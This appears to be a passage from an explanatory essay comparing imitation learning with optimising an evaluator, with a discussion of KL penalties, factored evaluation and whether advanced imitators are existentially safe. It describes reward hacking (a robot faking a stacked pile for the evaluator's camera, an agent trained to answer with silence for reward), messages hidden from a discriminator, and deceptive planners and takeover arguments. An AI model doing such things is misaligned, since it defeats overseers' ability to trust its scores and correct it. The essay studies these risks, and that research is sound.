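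*Learning When to Stop* (2026) uses a stricter benchmark, the chance that a policy departs from the expert at any point in a run. The paper assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Suppose the human drops the blocks from 5 per cent of starting positions and stacks them from the rest. A robot that always drops them then scores better than one that always stacks them slowly, because the first departs from the human in 95 per cent of runs and the second in all of them.

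### Which causes lead to this result

The closest imitation can be the worst behaviour only if the robot cannot closely reproduce the demonstrator's successes, it can reproduce the failures, and the measure gives little credit for succeeding in another way. Not every cause of imitation failure creates all three conditions.

| Cause | Does matching whole rollouts favour the human's failures? |
|---|---|
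| Different body | Yes, if the robot can succeed only in its own way |
| Missing sense or knowledge | Only if the robot must compensate in a way the human never does |
| Network too small | Yes, if it can represent the failures but not the successes |
| Too few demonstrations | Not in itself, though short failures may be easier to learn |
| Poor local optimum | It can, if training stops where only the failures look human |
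| Play data without the task | Yes, for as long as the robot knows only how to knock blocks over |
| The policy's own mistakes | No, they cause failures that training did not favour |

Shah was therefore right to grant that not every item on his list would make the robot do what the human does 5 per cent of the time. A missing sense is the least obvious case. If a robot without touch can insert a peg using the human's method but succeeds only half the time, its closest imitation is to try every time, because failing on purpose would make it less like the human. The conflict appears when the robot has to do something new to succeed, like the student in the maze that had to turn and look.

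Training can improve the closest imitation if the robot lacks skill, but not if its body makes fast stacking impossible. Suppose the robot succeeds in a share $c$ of its attempts at fast stacking and otherwise drops the blocks as the human does. The KL divergence with the robot's distribution first is still infinite for any policy that sometimes stacks slowly, so the closest policy always attempts fast stacking. At $c=0.1$ it stacks the blocks in 10 per cent of trials, although the robot could stack them slowly in every trial. As training raises $c$, the closest policy succeeds more often, and at $c=0.95$ it copies the human exactly. If the robot's body keeps $c$ at zero, more training only makes it fail more reliably.

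A 2019 forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, proposes copying people with a program that predicts what they do next. In the discussion below it, the post's author replied to Christiano that the block-stacking failure comes from too few samples or a poor approximation of ideal prediction, and that such an imitator will learn everything a human does that it can learn. This is a good answer when more samples or a better approximation would fix the failure. But the proposal assumes that the candidate policies include the human's own, and in the block-stacking example they don't. If every candidate gives fast stacking zero probability, they are all ruled out the first time the human stacks fast.

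The author also objected that wanting the robot to solve the task anyway is a wish for a safe and more capable system, not a complaint about imitation. Christiano half agrees, saying that exact imitation is not what the user wants in this case. They differ mainly over how often the case will arise, which should be rarely for a robot arm under teleoperation. Christiano was mostly concerned with models that imitate groups of their own copies, which would outgrow any fixed capacity.

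## Choosing between imitating the human and optimising an evaluation

If the closest imitation is a bad policy, the developer has to reward something other than closeness. In the block-stacking essay on Arbital, Christiano falls back on maximisation. The policy can maximise an inferred reward for outcomes, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or the score its actions get from an **evaluator**, a person or model that rates them. Developers of language models usually combine maximisation with imitation by training the model to score well and penalising it for moving away from a policy that only imitates.

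### What each objective rewards

Direct imitation of whole outcomes favours a robot that always knocks the pile over, and the developer may not notice this from the training loss. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of people who always solve a Sudoku and a model that can't. A discriminator can detect the failure by checking the grid, whereas log loss doesn't show how bad the model is in absolute terms. But if the task is to produce pictures of cats, the model could hide messages in its pictures that the discriminator cannot detect. Log loss avoids this problem because it scores the probability the model assigns to the human's actual answer.

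Inverse reinforcement learning looks further ahead than cloning because, as *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) notes, methods of this kind take account of cumulative reward. But the result depends on what the reward can measure. In Abbeel and Ng's version from 2004, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the developer chooses, and the learner looks for a policy whose average features are close to the human's. Suppose one feature records whether the pile stands and another whether the trial ends within four seconds. The human always finishes in time, even when the pile falls, but the robot does so only when it fails. If the robot fails with probability $f$, the squared distance between the two sets of averages is

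$$(f-0.05)^2 + (1-f)^2$$

This is lowest at $f=0.525$, so the closest robot drops the blocks in more than half its trials. The developer has to leave out whatever the robot cannot match. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues did this in their blocked maze by rewarding only the robot's horizontal position.

An evaluator can reward ways of succeeding that appear in no demonstration. If it scores a slowly stacked pile at 0.9 and a fallen one at 0, the best policy stacks slowly every time and is more reliable than the human. But suppose the robot can also push the blocks together behind its gripper, where they look like a perfect pile in the evaluator's camera image and score 1. Maximising the score then leads the robot to use this trick, even if it rarely did so at first.

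A penalty for leaving an imitator's behaviour can sometimes separate the useful behaviour from the trick. Let $\pi_0$ be the imitator, $R$ the score and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ gives each outcome $x$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose the imitator fails in 98 per cent of trials, stacks slowly in 2 per cent and performs the trick once in a million.

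| Penalty weight β | Pile falls | Slow stacking | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | under 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 65% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With $\beta=0.1$, the policy does almost exactly what the user wants. This works because the imitator sometimes stacks slowly, which the human never does. If the imitator gave slow stacking zero probability, the policy would never stack slowly at any value of $\beta$. The trick must also be much rarer than slow stacking under the imitator. If the imitator performed the trick once in a thousand trials, the policy with $\beta=0.1$ would perform it in 12 per cent of trials.

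### Why the penalty can fail

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that learned imitators will often give such tricks too much probability. The developer wants the policy to stay close to the human, but the penalty keeps it close only to the imitator. Suppose the human never presses a certain button, and both the imitator and the policy press it one time in 1,000. The divergence from human to imitator, which log loss reduces, is only 0.001, and the divergence from policy to imitator is zero, but the divergence from policy to human is infinite.

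The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each explanation has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, and from then on predicts actions that earn a nearly maximal score. If the event has never happened, both fit the recordings equally well, so the variant keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original, where $\Delta$ is the number of extra bits needed to write it as a program. A policy that waits for the event and then switches to such actions therefore diverges from the imitator by only about $\Delta$ bits in total, however long it acts afterwards and however well the humans in the recordings behaved.

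More recordings help very little. As they accumulate, the simplest event that has not yet happened takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also tested a language model, Mixtral, and limited how far the agent could diverge from the imitator in each conversation. They measured divergence in nats, units based on the natural logarithm. A limit of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the imitator does about once in 22,000 times. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a separate model rated the student's replies as positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say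 nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same silence with moderate success, using nearly all of the allowed divergence.

GPT-3.5 rated the original Mixtral teacher's transcript above the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent of pairs, and above the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from real teachers, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the imitator.

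Most of the divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence. Once the transcript contained a few empty turns, Mixtral also predicted more of them, so staying silent added little divergence. In longer conversations with the same total divergence, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A limit of 10 nats over 256 tokens is therefore not strict, even though it averages only 0.04 nats per token. Developers should limit the divergence over a whole rollout.

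The experiment kept six training runs, all on one task, and the harm was rudeness. It shows that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It doesn't test the theorem's more alarming step, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, because silence was an easy pattern for other reasons.

A different measure of distance would not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, only the actions that maximise the score become more likely, even if the imitator copies the human perfectly. If the limit is 0.05, the stacking robot can raise the probability of the trick by the full 0.05. A KL penalty at least prevents the policy from doing anything that has zero probability under the imitator.

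Their own proposal changes the imitator. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. Suppose one model gives waiting 0.6 and going 0.4, and another gives each 0.5. The imitator then waits with probability 0.5, goes with probability 0.4, and asks the human in the remaining 10 per cent of cases. If the true model is in the set, no action is more likely under this imitator than under the human, so the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the human. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under this imitator. The requests for help become rarer over time.

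Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and the guarantee holds only if the human's policy is among the candidates. The guarantee also protects against harm without making the policy useful. Because the human never stacks slowly, the penalty would rule out slow stacking along with the trick, and the robot could only knock the pile over or ask for help.

### Meeting halfway

The human can remove much of the conflict by succeeding in a way the robot can copy. Christiano turns this into a game with three players in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*:

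- The human always completes the task and, within that limit, tries to look like the learner.
- The learner tries to look like the human.
- A discriminator sees what each of them did and guesses which is which.

In the blocks example, the discriminator would soon use fast completion to identify the human. The human would then slow down, so the robot could match a successful demonstration. The human has to complete the task every time, so the robot would have no failures to copy. In the video game where the learner could not collect a star, the human would stop collecting stars and look for other ways to score.

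In this game, the learner acquires only what Christiano calls the intersection of the two players' abilities, which can be much weaker than the abilities of either player. If the human can move only by walking and the learner only by crawling, both can cross a room, but not in the same way, so the learner never learns to cross it. More precisely, training fails if the discriminator can divide the ways of doing the task into a human set and a learner set, and neither player can learn anything in the other's set.

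AI tools can widen the range of human demonstrations that a learned policy can imitate. Arbital's comparison of this proposal with Abbeel and Ng's method suggests that the human could direct a computer-controlled game character with instructions such as "move to point X". The character would then move less like a human, but the human would still choose the strategy. Teleoperating a robot arm has a similar effect, as does using a gripper that vibrates when the demonstrator exceeds the robot's limits. Christiano notes that researchers already choose tasks and methods to suit what their systems can manage.

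The full game takes a lot of human effort, because the human has to work out what distinguishes their behaviour from the learner's, either by trial and error or from the discriminator's explanations. To reduce this work, Christiano would play the game only occasionally once the system is in use. The system would pause before some actions, and the human would produce their own action without seeing the proposed one. The discriminator would then compare the two. Since the learner can't predict which actions will be checked, it has to choose every action as if it will be.

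Christiano argues that a carefully engineered catastrophe is unlikely because the learner never optimises for anything outside the game, and because a catastrophic action would let the discriminator identify it. This is reassuring only for harms that the discriminator can detect. The learner is still rewarded for fooling the discriminator, so it isn't penalised for a harmful difference that the discriminator misses, such as the messages hidden in pictures. The discriminator also has to distinguish success from failure. Meeting halfway therefore needs a competent evaluator too, although it relies on one less than maximising a score does.

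### Factored cognition and factored evaluation

In the 2019 exchange, Christiano explained that his argument against mimicry was mostly about imitating an *amplified* human, meaning one who works with many AI assistants. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to use machine learning for reasoning, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 smaller tasks to fast copies of themselves. If each copy can delegate in the same way, and so on, the group might answer questions that no individual could. **Factored cognition** is the general method of splitting difficult thinking into many small, mostly independent steps. Because each step is small, people can record themselves doing it, and a model can learn to imitate them.

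Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes how training could build up such a group:

1. A human answers questions with help from the current model $M$. Hubinger calls the pair $\text{Amp}(M)$.
2. Training teaches $M$ to give the same answers as $\text{Amp}(M)$, without the human.
3. The human then works with the improved model, and the process repeats.

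In the limit, the model would behave like an endless tree of humans consulting one another. Hubinger notes that reaching this limit requires infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. If each person consults 100 assistants, a tree with three layers of assistants already contains over a million people, and 15 minutes of work from each adds up to about 29 years. As the tree grows, it eventually exceeds the capacity of any fixed network, so the network is certain to fall short of it. Small models were in the same situation when they learned less from a strong reasoner's solutions than from simpler ones.

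The error can build up from round to round. Suppose training matches whole answers, and in each round the model's best answers differ from the demonstrator's by a KL divergence of 1. The demonstrator gives up on 5 per cent of questions at first, and in later rounds gives up as often as the model they consult. After five rounds, the model gives up on 89 per cent of questions, according to the formula for a student copying long proofs. A demonstrator who kept trying when the model gave up would slow this down, but training would still reward the model for giving up.

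**Factored evaluation** uses the same kind of tree to score answers. In Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, someone wants to know whether to have laser eye surgery, and two experts disagree. The person can't judge the experts' answers directly but can ask simpler questions, such as which factors matter. If those answers are also hard to judge, the person can ask something simpler still, such as which factors ten relevant online posts discuss, and check the answer by reading the posts. Each result helps the person judge the question above it in the tree, until they can tell which expert gave the better answer. If the expert is a model, this judgement is its reward. Ought describes this as effectively amplification with reinforcement learning in place of imitation.

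Shah claimed in the 2019 exchange that, when the human and the learner differ, imitating factored cognition gives the wrong incentives and optimising factored evaluation gives the right ones. A model that cannot write the assisted human's 100-step arguments imitates the human most closely by giving up. Under factored evaluation, the same model can earn full credit for a sound ten-step argument that no human would have written.

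Shah's conclusion follows if the evaluator ranks answers correctly. He also saw a drawback to evaluation: it requires a model that judges work well in addition to one that does the work, though one model could learn both. If splitting up a task helps people do it but doesn't help them check it, imitation has the advantage.

### How well an evaluator withstands optimisation

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested factored evaluation with people. Experts read film reviews and wrote 49 claims about them, 24 true and 25 false. For each claim, they built a small tree of supporting statements and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of a tree. A claim passed if the combined judgements accepted every step.

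With the best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the results, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. With another reasonable choice of settings, about 40 per cent of the accepted claims were false. Judges disagreed widely and often failed to notice that a tree lacked an essential piece of evidence. Rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, which made it hard to point out something the review didn't contain.

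A low rate of false acceptance gives much less protection when the policy is optimised for a high score. If each wrong answer has a 4 per cent chance of passing and a model tries 100 different wrong answers, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Reinforcement learning then makes that kind of answer more common. This failure is known as reward hacking, in which a system does what the reward specifies and not what its designer meant. Van Roy (2025) illustrates it in *Reward Learning* with the story of King Midas. Language model evaluators are cheaper than people, but RAND reports that they show bias, low robustness and disagreement with experts, especially in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

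Another participant in the 2019 exchange objected to Shah's view, suggesting that reinforcement learning had mostly avoided exploiting learned rewards only because it had used little computation. With enough computation, training would eventually find any flaw in the evaluator and reinforce behaviour that exploits it. Christiano answered that a KL penalty or meeting halfway might help, though both seemed tricky. He also argued that the evaluator has to be secure in any case, because a competitive system has to search many possible actions for the one that scores best, and a group of assisted humans does this too.

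The participant replied that a human who runs such a search can adapt it to the situation, for example by testing fewer candidates or avoiding kinds of action likely to get misleadingly high scores. Reinforcement learning applies whatever limits the designer set in advance. This flexibility is an advantage of imitation, but it shrinks as the imitated system does more searching. Christiano's reply shows that imitation still needs a reliable evaluator, but not that optimising against an unreliable one is as safe as imitation.

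### Are advanced imitators safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute the claim that imitation learning could cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, whereas advanced imitators will probably imitate them well.

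Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that imitation could produce a dangerous planner. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to predict them should learn something like the planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. For instance, a human might plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Krueger was uncertain how much this matters. He noted that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless and that developers could choose models that are less able to plan.

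Cohen and Hutter reply that a model capable of taking over the world could also distinguish human plans from optimal ones. People never plan without limits, so a model that predicted unlimited planning would be inaccurate. If a small change to the model would improve its predictions, training will probably make that change. They also rebut five other arguments, and their replies depend to different degrees on accurate imitation.

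| Argument they address | Their reply | Does the reply need accurate imitation? |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns to plan without human limits (Krueger) | Training would correct the resulting bad predictions | Yes |
| The model continues a story about a superintelligence that takes over (Branwen) | A human author couldn't write a plan that works in the real world | Yes |
| A hidden planner behaves well in training so that it can act later (Hubinger and others) | It adds nothing to accuracy, so training would wear it away | Partly, since training has to remove what doesn't help |
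| Predicting human reasoning requires a part that can plan (Yudkowsky) | Working out a plan does not carry it out | No |
| A part that directs the model's attention seeks power to predict better (Yudkowsky) | Its simplest view of its own actions covers only the computation | No |
| The model believes that simulated beings produced its data (Christiano) | Simpler explanations fit the data equally well | No |

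The basic argument and the reply to Krueger both depend on how accurately the policy imitates the human. Cohen and Hutter assume that imitation will be good, and Krueger's second premise is that it won't be exact. Every cause of imitation failure in robots gives some reason to doubt Cohen and Hutter's assumption. Training can't favour a better model of the human over a worse one if the policy class excludes the better model, if the optimiser never finds it, or if the recordings don't distinguish the two.

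But inaccurate imitation alone does not establish Krueger's conclusion. The robot that always knocks over the blocks imitates badly because it lacks an ability, and it endangers no one. A model would be dangerous in the way Krueger describes only if it failed to copy human limits while planning at least as well as humans do. That requires uneven abilities, which AI systems often have. Shah expected AI to become capable of causing a catastrophe before it could imitate a human exactly. If he is right, Cohen and Hutter's main premise will hold only roughly between those two points.

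Their argument is also weaker for an amplified demonstrator. It relies on the record of what humans have done, and there is no such record for a tree of a million humans and models. The tree might behave as well as its members, but that needs a separate argument.

Cohen was the lead author of both papers, and their conclusions are compatible. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator may give a harmful action a probability of one in a million. A system that samples its actions from the imitator's probabilities will take that action about once in a million such situations. An optimiser with only a loose penalty for departing from the imitator may take it every time. An imitator can therefore be safe to run by itself but unsafe as the only restraint on an optimiser.

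Cohen and Hutter see a much larger danger in agents trained to plan competently over the long term. Scoring a single answer before anyone acts on it encourages a model to plan less than rewarding it for what happens months later does. So when people can judge a model's actions, a developer who has to maximise something should prefer scores for those actions to scores for distant outcomes.

### Matching the objective to the cause

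Direct imitation is the safer default when the policy could learn to copy the human more closely, because it doesn't reward the policy for finding flaws in a score. There is a strong case for optimising an evaluation when the robot can succeed only by doing the task differently from the human.

| Cause of the gap | Safer objective | Condition it needs | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's body rules out the human's method | Imitation of a human who adapts, or an evaluator's score if nobody can | A method both can use, or success that is easy to check | Moderate for adapted demonstrations, from small experiments; the three-player game is only a proposal |
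| Missing sense or knowledge | Imitation of a human with the same information | The human can still do the task | Moderate, from small robot experiments |
| Network too small for a fixed demonstrator | Imitation of simpler demonstrations | A simpler method that works | Moderate, from tests on language models |
| Amplified demonstrator that outgrows the network | Evaluator's score for single answers, with a limit on total divergence from an imitator | The evaluator withstands search, and the imitator seldom produces harmful tricks | Weak: mostly argument, with one experiment in which the limit failed |
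| Too few demonstrations | Imitation, with requests for help when unsure | A human stays available | Strong in theory, but the ideal method is impractical |
| Training settled on a poor solution | Imitation, trained again | Another run finds a better policy | Strong where a rerun has succeeded |
| Play data without the task | Imitation, after recording the task | The robot can perform what the recordings show | Moderate, from reasoning and related experiments |
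| The policy's own mistakes | Imitation with corrections in the situations it reaches | The human can recover from those mistakes | Strong, from proofs and experiments |
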